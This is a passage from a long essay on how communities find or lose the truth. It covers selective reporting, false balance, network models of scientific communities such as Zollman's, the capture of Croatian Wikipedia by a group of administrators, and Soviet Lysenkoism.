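A policymaker who saw all the small studies would see about 600 cures in 1,000 patients, which is overwhelming evidence for the new treatment. The propagandist sends her only the 17 in which the treatment did badly. If she is deciding whether the cure rate is 60% or 40%, a study in which four patients out of ten recovered makes 40% look 2.25 times as likely as 60%. If she takes 17 such studies for a fair sample, she will reach odds of about a million to one in favour of the wrong answer.

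Scientists can leave the propagandist fewer results to choose from by running larger studies. The policymaker can also protect herself by asking what he has left out, like the shrewd judge in Milgrom and Roberts's analysis. But if she ignores anyone whose motives she suspects, as the two camps in the Lyme dispute do, she may stop listening to honest critics.

Lawsuits in the 1990s forced American cigarette companies to hand over millions of pages of internal documents, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that they had deceived the public about smoking. Newspapers that quoted industry spokesmen could not demand these documents, so their readers did not have the evidence that the courts eventually saw.

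### False balance

Journalists often try to be fair by quoting someone from each side. If nearly all experts are on one side, this creates false balance, the impression that experts are evenly divided. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff reported in 2004 that about half of the articles on global warming they sampled from four leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes.

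The psychologist Derek Koehler tested the effect of false balance in 2016. All his participants learned how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts and distinguished less clearly between nearly unanimous panels and split ones. Even when the panel was nearly unanimous, they were less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Printing the true count beside the comments is therefore not a complete remedy.

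When scientists refuse to debate people who deny well-established findings, the denial may do more harm. Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch tested this in six experiments published in 2019. Participants encountered a denier's arguments on subjects such as vaccination. Either nobody replied, or someone corrected the facts, exposed the denier's rhetorical technique (such as demanding that a vaccine be completely safe) or did both. Attitudes to vaccination and intentions to be vaccinated suffered most when nobody replied. Either kind of reply reduced the damage, and using both was no better than using one. Replies did not backfire, even among American conservatives.

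Koehler's result is relevant to whether to put a lone dissenter on stage beside a representative of the majority. Schmid and Betsch's participants had already encountered the denier, so the only choice left was whether to reply. A reply reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it, so Schmid and Betsch accept that a scientist should stay away if this would get the event cancelled, but should attend if it will go ahead anyway. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* suggests warning people about a misleading technique before they encounter it.

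Answering a falsehood can also make it look more popular than it is. In the Olympics experiment by Wack and colleagues, people who had seen a fact-check of a false claim were slightly more likely to think that others in their country would believe the claim. The effect was about an eighth of a standard deviation, whereas fact-checks that confirmed true claims improved people's own judgements of those claims by at least 0.7.

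### The case for closing one's mind

Some philosophers have concluded that a person who already believes the truth may do better to avoid its critics. *What's so bad about echo chambers?* (2023) reviews their arguments using two imaginary people who read only sources that share their view of climate change and distrust all others. One accepts the science and the other rejects it. Jennifer Lackey argues that the one who accepts it has nothing to gain by consulting a climate change denier, and could pick up false beliefs. She thinks a bad echo chamber is bad because of its content, not its structure. Elzinga thinks it also matters how a group handles information, including its habits of discussion and the algorithms that choose what its members see. A group with good sources can still reach false conclusions if its members reason badly.

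In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), Jeremy Fantl defends closed-mindedness more directly, arguing that people can know an argument is misleading without being able to find the flaw in it. The Greek philosopher Zeno argued that a runner can never finish a race, because he must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on for ever. Few people can explain exactly what is wrong with this argument, but they are right to keep believing that runners finish races.

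Taken too far, this reasoning would justify ignoring all contrary evidence. Someone who knows a bridge is safe can infer that any evidence against its safety is misleading, so it seems she need not look at it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, who credited this puzzle to Saul Kripke, replied that new evidence can take knowledge away. Once an engineer reports a crack, that person may no longer know the bridge is safe, in which case she can't use that knowledge to dismiss the report.

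Whether listening to critics makes someone more accurate depends on how likely she is to be right already, and on how well she can tell good arguments from bad. Listening helps if:

chance she is wrong × chance that the critics correct her > chance she is right × chance that they mislead her

Critics will make someone who is 90% likely to be right more accurate only if they are more than nine times as likely to correct her when she is wrong as to mislead her when she is right. In Carro and colleagues' debates, 19 of the 54 people who began with a wrong answer gave it up, as did 4 of the 38 who began with a right one, so people were about 3.3 times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one. At those rates, hearing a debate would help people whose chance of being right was below about 77% and harm those whose chance was higher. The rates would differ on other subjects, but the calculation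 helps explain both Mill's enthusiasm for critics and Lackey's caution about them.

Carey and Ventham, in *There is no fresh air*, go further than Lackey. They argue that everyone belongs to many echo chambers, even by Nguyen's definition, and that this is often good for people. Nobody has time to examine every claim, so people have to rely on groups that boost some sources and dismiss others. Nguyen admits to using such a shortcut. He stops trusting a person or group on any social or moral question if they support therapy to change people's sexual orientation.

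*What's so bad about echo chambers?* replies that even an echo chamber full of truths harms its members, because they never develop reasons that can withstand a challenge. Like Mill's argument about dead dogma, this objection mainly concerns how well people understand their beliefs. A more serious problem for accuracy is that members can't easily tell whether their echo chamber protects truth or error. To use the inequality above, a person has to estimate her own chance of being right, and someone who has grown up hearing only a falsehood will probably estimate it as highly as someone who has grown up hearing only the truth.

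Nguyen illustrates this with a teenager whose family and school belong to an echo chamber. She is curious and careful and seeks out new sources, but she judges their reliability by beliefs she learned at home, so she rejects the good ones. When outsiders turn out to be hostile, as her family predicted, she trusts her family more. If she had met the outside sources first, she would probably have found her family's views strange. The order in which people receive evidence shouldn't decide what they believe, so Nguyen suggests that she suspend all her beliefs and start again, giving every source the same initial trust, though he doubts she would ever see a reason to do so.

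She could usefully ask whether her group distrusts particular outsiders because they have often been wrong or just because they are outsiders. But the volunteers who judged blaps show how easily politics can distort a person's impression of who has been right.

Some people do leave insulated communities. Derek Black, the child of a prominent American white nationalist, was a star of the movement's talk radio as a teenager. At college, almost everyone shunned Black, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, began inviting Black to Shabbat dinners. Over time Black came to trust Stevenson, left the movement and spent years rebuilding a view of the world. Nguyen thinks the turning point was trust in an outsider, not exposure to neutral facts. Conspiracy believers changed their minds after a few minutes of relevant evidence, but they were giving up a single theory, while Black had to give up the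 family's whole account of whom to believe.

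## How partial isolation can help a community find the truth

Lackey and Fantl defended closed-mindedness in people who already have the truth. A community that is still looking for the truth may also have a reason to limit what its members hear. If everyone hears everything, they may all settle on the same answer before anyone has properly tested the alternatives.

The danger is greatest when people can learn about an option only by trying it. Doctors who stop prescribing a drug also stop finding out how well it works, so they can wrongly abandon it even if they share all their results. In an information cascade, by contrast, people go wrong because they see each other's choices without the evidence behind them.

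### Zollman's model

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem with a model adapted from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. O'Connor and Weatherall's later simulation of distrust has the same basic set-up. Scientists choose between an old treatment, A, which cures half of all patients, and a new one, B, which is slightly better, and only those who favour B test it. In Zollman's 2007 version, they trust each other fully, but each sees only their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. They know that B is either slightly better or slightly worse than A, but not which. The simulation runs until everyone uses A or everyone is nearly certain that B is better.

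Suppose B cures 55% of patients, and the scientists think the rate is either 55% or 45%. Each cure then multiplies the odds that B is better by 11/9 (55 divided by 45), and each failure divides them by the same amount. Six scientists form a ring, so that scientist 1 is next to scientists 2 and 6. Those who favour B each treat ten patients with it, and scientist 1 happens to see fewer cures than expected.

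| Scientist | Confidence in B at the start | Patients cured with B | Confidence afterwards if everyone sees all results | Confidence afterwards if each sees only two neighbours' results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 3 of 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 65% | 5 of 10 | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | 55% | 5 of 10 | 35% | 55% |
| 4 | 60% | 5 of 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 40% | Used A | 23% | 40% |
| 6 | 45% | Used A | 27% | 27% |

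The four testers cured 18 patients out of 40. A treatment that cures 55% does that badly or worse about 13% of the time. If everyone sees all the results, all six scientists end up less than 50% confident that B is better, and they all use A from then on. They then get no new evidence about B that could correct their mistake.

In the ring, scientists 3 and 4 have not heard about the bad batch and keep using B. If each cures six of their next ten patients, scientist 2 will see scientist 3's results, raise their confidence in B from 45% to 55%, and return to using it.

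A community that wrongly preferred B would keep collecting evidence about it and would probably discover the mistake. A community that wrongly preferred A would stop collecting evidence about B, so only this mistake can last. In Zollman's simulations, communities in which everyone saw everyone else's evidence agreed fastest but were wrong more often than communities with sparser networks.

Zollman used the term "transient diversity" for a temporary spread of competing views that lets a community test several before settling on one. Strong opinions can also produce it, because stubborn scientists don't drop a treatment after one bad batch of results. When Zollman gave his scientists extremely strong starting opinions, the fully connected community did best. Stubborn scientists who also heard little from each other often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, so combining strong opinions with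 limited communication was worse than using either alone.

### Peptic ulcers

Zollman's historical example is the peptic ulcer. In 2005 Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for discovering that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause. Researchers had first proposed a bacterial cause in 1875, and for decades that theory competed with the theory that too much stomach acid caused ulcers. In 1954 Palmer, an American gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and concluded that earlier sightings came from contamination.

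Most researchers abandoned the bacterial theory of ulcers and worked on acid. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him. Warren saw the bacteria in 1979. Marshall grew so frustrated with sceptical colleagues that he drank a solution containing them, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics.

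Zollman thinks the truth might have come out sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study or found it convincing. But Palmer's mistake differs from the bad luck in the model. He used a stain that doesn't show this bacterium well, so another thousand samples with the same stain would probably have misled him again. The field needed people who used other methods, as Warren did with a silver stain, and isolation would have helped only if it had kept such people at work. Isolation can also keep a good treatment from spreading. Lykoudis seems to have had the right treatment, but he could not get other doctors to learn from him.

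### A narrow range of cases

In Zollman's simulations, B cured 50.1% of patients, on average one more in every 1,000 than A. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the model with other numbers, at least 10,000 times for each setting. With ten scientists and batches of 1,000 patients, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points when B cured 51%. They found no advantage when B cured 52.5% or more.

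Community size mattered too. In communities of 100 with B at 50.1%, the ring always reached the right answer, and the fully connected network did so 99.12% of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected network. If each round is a year of medical practice, the ring is too slow to be practical.

Partial isolation therefore helps in this model when there are few scientists, their samples are small and the treatments are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that this is odd, because scientists in these cases are already short of data. They suggest it would be better for some scientists to keep testing the less promising treatment, or for the field to demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory. Either remedy would prevent the community from settling early while still letting everyone see all the results.

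They also cite models in which more communication is better for finding the truth. In one, scientists sometimes try the option they think is worse. In another, biased researchers try to sway the rest, as the tobacco industry did, and well-connected scientists are better at resisting that influence.

Reducing contact is only one way to prevent early agreement. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compares it with others, including larger communities and stronger starting beliefs, and finds that gains in accuracy often use up a lot of resources. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) adds that whatever keeps scientists' views apart can also delay agreement on a good theory. In medicine, that delay harms patients if doctors go on prescribing the worse treatment.

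### Experiments on problem solving

Most research on networks and problem solving concerns problems with hundreds or thousands of possible solutions. Researchers picture such a problem as a landscape in which each place is a solution and its height is the solution's quality. Someone who only walks uphill will stop at the nearest peak, which may be a low one, so problems with more peaks are harder.

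In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated people who searched for solutions to a complex problem and copied the best solution among their contacts. Groups in which everyone could see everyone else's solution improved quickly but soon settled on the same one. Groups in which information spread slowly explored more and did better in the long run.

Experiments with people produced conflicting results. In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported 256 web experiments with groups of 16. Groups whose networks spread information quickly did better, even on a problem expected to favour slower networks. In 2016 Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd found the opposite. In their computer task, players in fully connected groups copied successful members and soon had similar solutions, while partly connected groups kept more varied solutions and developed complex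 ones that no fully connected group reached.

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 contests in which data scientists worked on difficult statistical problems in teams with fast or slow communication networks. The slow teams consistently found better solutions.

These results depend partly on how people use the information they receive. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated groups of 100 in ten different networks. Each person looked at three contacts' solutions and considered either the most successful or the most common one. They adopted it if it beat their own solution, and otherwise tried a small change to their own.

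When people copied their most successful contact, slow networks did better, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, because a fast network led everyone to the first fairly good solution. Fast networks did better when people copied the most common solution among their contacts. A solution that only one person has found is seldom the most common among three contacts, so it spreads slowly and the others keep searching. A fast network then helps good solutions spread while the group is still exploring. On difficult problems, copying the most common solution did better than copying the most successful contact in every network.

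Mason and Watts's players seem to have behaved this way. They were much more likely to copy a solution if two or three of the people they could see were using it. Centola, in *The network science of collective intelligence*, blames the design of the game, which he says let players see how popular solutions were across the group. He also doubts that players recruited online resemble professionals working under pressure.

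Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, offer a different explanation. In their simulation, people have different skills that let them see solutions others can't. People can copy a contact's solution or ask contacts to suggest a next step. When people only copied, a group arranged in a line did better than one in which everybody was in contact, but it did worse when they only asked for suggestions.

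When groups mostly copied, their best solution was worse than the best one found by the same people working alone, although copying raised the average member's score. Copying is therefore a bigger concern for a research team that needs one breakthrough than for a hospital that wants all its doctors to be competent. Groups did well if they shared suggestions first and copied later.

The timing of contact also mattered in an experiment that Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer published in 2018. People in groups of three looked for the shortest route through a set of points. Some saw their partners' routes all the time, some never did, and some saw them only in certain rounds. Constant contact raised the average quality of the routes but made groups less likely to find the best one. Groups with occasional contact found the best route about as often as people who worked alone, and their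 average was about as good as that of groups in constant contact.

Occasional contact worked because people first searched separately and then learned from each other. Similarly, the small groups in Navajas and colleagues' experiment reached their own answers before the researchers averaged them. These studies don't support permanent isolation, because a group can't benefit from its best route if its members never compare routes.

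### Hong and Page's theorem

A slow network can preserve differences only between people who already search differently. In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page proved a theorem that people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability".

In Hong and Page's model, each person has a method for improving a solution and gets stuck at certain points. A group works in turns, so when one person gets stuck, another continues from there. They assume that nobody ever makes a solution worse and that, for every solution short of the best, somebody in the pool can improve it. They also assume that one method is better on average than any other. If the pool is large enough, a sufficiently large group chosen at random will then outperform an equally large group of the best individuals.

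For example, the best individual might solve seven problems out of ten. In a huge pool, many people use the best individual's method, and a group of top performers consists entirely of them. They get stuck on the same three problems, so the group also solves seven. A large random group contains every method, and by assumption somebody in it can always take the next step, so it solves all ten.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is trivial because its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. The theorem compares many copies of one person with a group that contains every useful method. Real experts are not copies of each other, and a real random group may lack the method it needs. Her objection is a good reason not to cite the theorem as proof that a varied committee will beat a committee of experts.

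A more modest claim still holds, which is that an extra member who gets stuck in the same places as everyone else adds nothing. This may be why groups of three copies of one language model gained nothing by discussing the jars of discs. The theorem also assumes that people recognise improvements, and in politics or morals they often don't.

Hong and Page use "diversity" to mean differences in how people search, and people from different backgrounds may or may not search differently. In Huang's model in *Landscapes and Bandits*, demographic diversity most helps groups whose members all search in the same way.

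### Kuhn and Popper on dogma

Thomas Kuhn gave a different reason for limiting criticism. He argued in the early 1960s that science students learn one theory from their textbooks and spend most of their careers working within it. When an experiment goes wrong, they usually blame themselves or their equipment. Kuhn thought this dogmatism made research thorough, because scientists who aren't always arguing about first principles can take on slow, expensive and detailed work. They learn from it exactly what to expect, so they notice when a result doesn't fit. If such results pile up, the field enters a crisis and may adopt a new theory.

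When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, looked for an unknown planet that could be pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 found Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and some astronomers proposed another planet, which they named Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Loyalty to Newton's theory had led some people to look for a planet that wasn't there, but it had also led astronomers to measure the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit very precisely.

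Popper agreed that such scientists existed, but he felt sorry for them and thought they had been badly taught. He feared what would happen to science if all scientists worked like that. But he also wrote that "a limited amount of dogmatism is necessary for progress", because nobody can discover how good a theory is unless someone defends it stubbornly.

Popper wanted stubborn people on different sides of a question, whereas Kuhn described a whole field committed to one theory. Zollman's model supports Popper. Scientists who refuse to give up B protect the community from a batch of misleading results, but if every scientist were that committed to A, nobody would test B. Even Kuhn thought it useful that scientists weigh the same evidence differently when two theories compete, since otherwise they would all switch at once.

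The model leaves out Kuhn's main point, though. It keeps B's success rate fixed, while real theories often improve as people work on them. A field that divided its effort equally among ten theories might not develop any of them far enough to find its flaws.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that some failures of an accepted theory become visible only when people compare it with a rival. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) presents a simulation based on this idea. Its "pluralist" scientists consider two theories of burning, phlogiston and oxygen, and track what each theory predicts and how much they favour it. Its "monist" scientists have a single set of estimates.

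In one simulation, half the pluralists observed how much gas a burning substance absorbed, which both the phlogiston and oxygen theories could explain. The other half observed that the substance gained weight, which favours oxygen. When the scientists told each other only what each theory predicted, those who observed the gas came to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both halves settled on oxygen.

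Scientists who share only their measurements may therefore fail to pass on what the measurements mean for the choice of theory. Hallgren and colleagues say that they did not test whether preserving an unpopular theory is useful, since both theories were always available and nobody had to choose which experiments to run.

### Separate groups and silent members

The scientists in Zollman's ring hear little from distant colleagues, but they are free to act on whatever they learn. Members of an insulated community often lack that freedom. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, changed the model so that scientists also prefer to do what their neighbours do. Each scientist chooses the treatment with the higher score:

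score = expected success rate + k × (neighbours who use it − neighbours who use the other one)

Here k is the strength of the wish to conform. Suppose k is 0.1, and a scientist expects B to cure 55% of patients and A to cure 50%. If three of her four neighbours use A, then A scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and B scores 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35, so she uses A even though she believes B is better.

Without conformity, groups of ten in randomly generated networks all settled on the better treatment, B, 96% of the time. With conformity at k = 0.1, they did so only 55% of the time. At k = 0.5, groups with more treatments to choose from did about as well as chance, picking the best of three 34% of the time and the best of five 19% of the time. Conformity did less harm when B was much better than A.

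Conformity was sometimes useful in Barkoczi and Galesic's simulation, but the simulated people adopted a common solution only if it beat their own. Weatherall and O'Connor's scientists conform for the sake of conforming, as many of Asch's subjects did when they gave answers they knew to be wrong.

Conformity can also hide disagreement. With k at 1, everyone in the group used the same treatment 99% of the time, but the whole group also believed in it only about 16% of the time. Weatherall and O'Connor compare this to Charles Maitland, an eighteenth-century British doctor. He had overseen variolation, an early form of smallpox inoculation, on a child in Turkey and so knew that it worked, but he hesitated to perform it in front of other British doctors.

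With k at 0.1, the ring did much better than the other networks compared. Someone on the border between a stretch of B users and a stretch of A users has only two neighbours, one using B and the other A, so their pressures cancel out and she can follow the evidence.

Isolation did the most harm where members were closely tied to each other and barely tied to anyone else. Weatherall and O'Connor joined two tight groups by a single link. When the wish to conform was strong enough, between a quarter and half of the simulations ended with one group permanently using A and the other using B, the better option. The member of the A group on the link saw the other group's results and learned that B was better, but she kept using A because everyone around her did, so she never produced results with B for her colleagues to see.

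More links to the outside don't necessarily solve the problem. If every member of a tight group has an outside contact who uses B, they can all learn that B is better and still use A because the others do.

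## What happens to communities that shut out challengers for years

Real communities can remove their critics and keep newcomers out for years. Simulations may include pressure on scientists to agree with their neighbours, but they don't include expulsion, and the students in Asch's experiments could go home when the experiment ended.

### How a few administrators captured the Croatian Wikipedia

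Volunteers write Wikipedia in more than 300 languages, and each language edition largely governs itself. Croatian and Serbian speakers can understand each other, but they have had separate editions since 2003. From 2011 or earlier until 2020, a small group of administrators, volunteers who can delete pages and block other editors, controlled the Croatian edition and slanted its history articles towards the far right. The Serbian edition used the same software and seemed just as attractive to nationalists, but no faction took it over in those years. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill interviewed 15 people, mostly editors and administrators, to find out why the two editions differed (*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, 2023).

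According to their account, the Croatian takeover happened gradually:

1. Between 2005 and 2007 the founding editors became much less active, and a second generation of administrators replaced them.
2. Only editors with the rank of "bureaucrat" can appoint administrators, and for a time the new leader was almost the only active one. Newcomers could rise only by befriending the leader's circle.
3. Another leading member set up private chat channels, where the group agreed on its positions before presenting them to everyone else as settled.
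4. That member gave two allies access to editors' IP addresses, which administrators use to catch people who run several accounts. One of the two later fabricated such data to fend off accusations.
5. The group used fake accounts to rig the election of administrators.

The edition had no written policy on blocking, so administrators could cite whatever rule was convenient. One blocked an editor for pointing out the edition's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Others repeatedly deleted a contributor's work on gay and transgender subjects for supposed faults in language or style. Several interviewees said many editors gave up, which left fewer people to object.

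Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac shows how shutting out challengers harmed accuracy. Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia for the Nazis and massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. The English, German, French and Spanish editions of Wikipedia called it a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020 the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp", and gave historians' estimates of the number of victims no more weight than the much lower figures of known deniers. The administrators created this false balance and could block anyone who tried to correct it.

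Outsiders knew about the problem for years. Editors began complaining in about 2007, and the first news stories appeared in 2010 (Smallbones, 2021, *Croatian Wikipedia*). In 2013 Croatia's education minister advised pupils not to use Croatian Wikipedia. Milekić (2018), in *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, called it an "incubator of right-wing radicalism". But editors from other languages rarely interfere in another edition, and Wikipedia's shared forum for complaints had no effective way to deal with an edition whose own administrators were the problem.

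Volunteers removed many of the administrators in 2020, and that November the wider community banned their leader from every edition of Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts the site, published an outside expert's report on what had happened in 2021. By then editors were returning and rewriting articles. One told Kharazian and colleagues that the new administrators had welcomed his article on minority languages in Croatia, which he could not have written under the old ones. The expert warned that the banned administrators might come back under new names.

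### Why disagreement helped the Serbian edition

A founder of the Serbian edition recalled that anyone who edited for a month became an administrator, and anyone who edited for two became a bureaucrat. This produced a large and varied leadership. One editor described its members as "always a mixed bunch", and another said they were split about 50–50 between liberals and right-wingers.

A split like this makes a takeover difficult because each side has a reason to watch the other and enough power to reverse its decisions. If a nationalist administrator blocks a liberal for complaining about bias, a liberal administrator can lift the block. One editor said that administrators on the Croatian edition feared only that another administrator would step in. That seldom happened once they all came from the same circle.

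Kharazian and colleagues think openness also needed rules. Serbian Wikipedia had a procedure for removing administrators. Only people with accounts at least three months old and enough recent edits could vote for administrators, which made it harder to rig elections with fake accounts. In June 2021, Croatian Wikipedia's page on administrators still described no way to remove one.

Size may explain part of the difference. Since 2016 the Serbian edition has had about 76% more active editors than the Croatian one, but Serbian also has about 49% more native speakers. The takeover could have caused the rest of the gap, since editors were leaving the Croatian edition.

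The expert's report partly blamed the decision to have separate national editions, which let people sort themselves by political opinion. One interviewee described the joint Serbo-Croatian edition as a place for "outcasts" from the others. A critic who moved there could write freely but no longer challenged the administrators he had left behind. But the Serbian edition came out of the same separation, so separation alone can't explain why the Croatian edition fell.

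The explanation rests on limited evidence. Most interviewees regarded the takeover as a threat, and two of the administrators said to have played key roles did not reply. Much of the evidence for a contrast between the early leaders comes from a founder of the Serbian edition, who might be expected to favour it. The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, noted in its review that the study is based on a single case.

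Later events also make the Serbian edition look less healthy. On 30 March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six of its most active editors and administrators from all its projects. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) report in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* that the Foundation gave no public reasons, but that Serbian magazines had accused the edition of nationalist bias, particularly about the Yugoslav wars. An experienced editor told them that the six included both supporters and opponents of the government and did not seem to be working together. The bans suggest that a mixture of liberals and right-wingers was not enough to keep the edition's articles reliable, though they don't show that one faction had captured it.

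Editors with different politics can still share a national bias, as Serbian liberals and Serbian nationalists might. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) cites a 2020 comparison of Wikipedia articles on 35 conflicts between groups, in which each language edition portrayed its own side as less immoral and less responsible than the other. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) describes how this can happen without anybody breaking the rules. Editors can write in neutral language and still produce a slanted article if all their sources come from one country's historians, and they are unlikely to notice if they have all read the same historians.

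### Politically mixed teams on the English Wikipedia

Comparing two Wikipedia editions can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of their other differences. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) compared more than 200,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science, all under the same rules.

The researchers inferred each editor's politics from how much text the editor had added to articles about American conservatism and American liberalism. Scores ran from −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative, and an article's polarization was the variance of its editors' scores. The measure is rough, since someone who edits pages about conservatism to criticise it would count as conservative. Among 28 American editors who described their politics in a survey, the correlation between their answers and their scores was 0.35.

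Shi and colleagues measured quality with a program that Wikimedia researchers had trained on articles graded by editors. It sorts articles into six classes, from "stub" to "featured article". It matched the human graders 63% of the time and was within one class of them 91% of the time. The program judges an article's content but doesn't check its claims against the facts, so a long, orderly article that was wrong about Jasenovac could still get a good grade.

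Articles with more polarized teams got higher grades, even after the researchers adjusted for article length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. The relationship was strongest in politics, where a one-unit increase in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 18.6, compared with 2.1 for social issues and 1.9 for science.

The figure for politics is so large because it describes a one-unit increase in variance, the most this scale allows. That increase would turn a team with identical politics into one with half its members at each extreme. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. Taken at face value, the result implies that a team with that much variance has about 12% better odds of a higher class than a team with none, which would raise an even chance to about 53%.

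Shi and colleagues studied how polarized teams worked by analysing the "talk pages" where editors argue about each article. The most polarized third of teams covered a range of topics about 6% narrower than the least polarized third, but used a vocabulary about 23% more varied. They seem to have concentrated on the disputed points and described them in more ways. Polarized teams also argued at greater length, and their discussions were less heated, as measured by a program that detects abusive comments.

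This calm depended on a balance of political views among editors. In the survey, editors who had tried alone to correct articles controlled by people of one political persuasion described bitter conflicts that often ended in bans. Their experience resembles that of the critics on the Croatian edition, and it shows that a lone dissenter may achieve little even on a site open to everyone.

Polarized teams cited Wikipedia's rules more often, most commonly the requirement for a neutral point of view and the ban on original research. The rules gave opponents an agreed way to judge a sentence, which is one of the conditions for argument to correct errors. An editor could ask for a reliable source that called a politician dishonest instead of trying to prove it. Administrators could lock a page or ban someone who ignored the rules.

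Wikipedia also publishes only one English article on each subject, so people who want to influence what it says about climate change have to deal with editors who disagree. Editors in the Balkans had four editions to choose from and could avoid each other.

Shi and colleagues could not establish that political balance caused the better grades, because editors choose which articles to work on. People willing to work with opponents may be more patient or skilled than those who leave, and might write good articles with anybody. A subject that attracts committed people from both sides may also attract more careful work. Adjusting for experience and number of edits reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. A proper test would randomly assign Wikipedia editors to mixed and one-sided teams, but many would probably quit, since they are volunteers.

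### Soviet biology after 1948

The Croatian administrators could only block people from a website. The Soviet state could put them in prison.

Trofim Lysenko was an agronomist who became famous around 1930 for soaking and chilling wheat seed before sowing it, which he said would increase harvests. He came to reject genetics, claiming that plants pass on characteristics they acquire from their surroundings. He promised new crop varieties within about three years, when ordinary breeders needed ten or more. He seldom properly compared treated and untreated fields. His evidence for the seed treatment came largely from questionnaires completed by collective farms, whose managers had good reasons to report success.

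Soviet geneticists publicly challenged Trofim Lysenko at conferences in 1936 and 1939, but the debate was not fair, because the police were arresting geneticists while it went on. Nikolai Vavilov, the most distinguished of them, was arrested in 1940 and died in prison in 1943.

In August 1948 the Soviet agricultural academy met to discuss Lysenko's ideas, and several scientists spoke against him. On the last day he announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, which Stalin had edited himself. Three scientists who had defended genetics recanted before the meeting closed. Asch's experiments suggest that losing allies makes the remaining doubters more likely to give in, and Soviet scientists faced a far worse threat than the embarrassment Asch's participants risked. The authorities then dismissed around 3,000 biologists, closed laboratories and removed genetics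 from schools and universities.

Because no one was free to object, bad ideas went straight into practice. Lysenko taught that plants of the same species don't compete, so Soviet foresters planted trees in dense clusters across the dry southern plains to shelter the fields. Most of the trees died. The amount of food lost because of his ideas is harder to estimate, because Soviet farming had many other problems, including the effects of forcing peasants into collective farms.

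Correction took about 17 years. Critics began to publish again around the time of Stalin's death in 1953, and in 1955 about 300 scientists signed a letter to the party leadership against Lysenko. He lost the presidency of the academy the next year, but the new Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, liked his promises, and Lysenko held the post again in the early 1960s. Meanwhile, nuclear physicists, whom the government needed, sheltered some geneticists in their institutes. This limited protection kept Soviet genetics alive, much as partial isolation protects an unpopular treatment in Zollman's model.

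Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, and newspapers began to criticise Lysenko within weeks. He lost control of his institute in 1965. A commission then inspected his experimental farm, where he claimed to have bred cows that gave richer milk, and found that the herd's milk yields had fallen and that his methods could not support his claims. Any competent inspector could have found this earlier if Lysenko had been required to allow inspections.

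East Germany had the same official ideology as the Soviet Union and was under strong Soviet influence. The East German geneticist Hans Stubbe tested Lysenko's claim that grafting one plant onto another changes its heredity, found no such effect, and published the result. Genetics survived there, and the authorities never suppressed it as the Soviet government had. The difference suggests that the amount of force behind Lysenko's ideas mattered more than the ideology.

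### When a star scientist dies

Scientists can also discourage challengers without police involvement. The title of *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The paper compares the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists in the United States who died while still active in research with similar specialities whose leading figures survived.

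After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published far fewer papers in the speciality, while researchers who had never written a paper with the star published about 8% more. These additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and they drew on different earlier research. After about five years, they had made up for the drop in the collaborators' output.

Few of the star scientists were editing journals or sitting on committees that awarded research grants when they died, so most could not have kept outsiders away directly. Azoulay and his colleagues suggest that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive. After a star died, fewer outsiders entered specialities where the star's collaborators held such positions or where researchers were closely tied to one another, so a close-knit group can apparently put off newcomers even without its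 leader.

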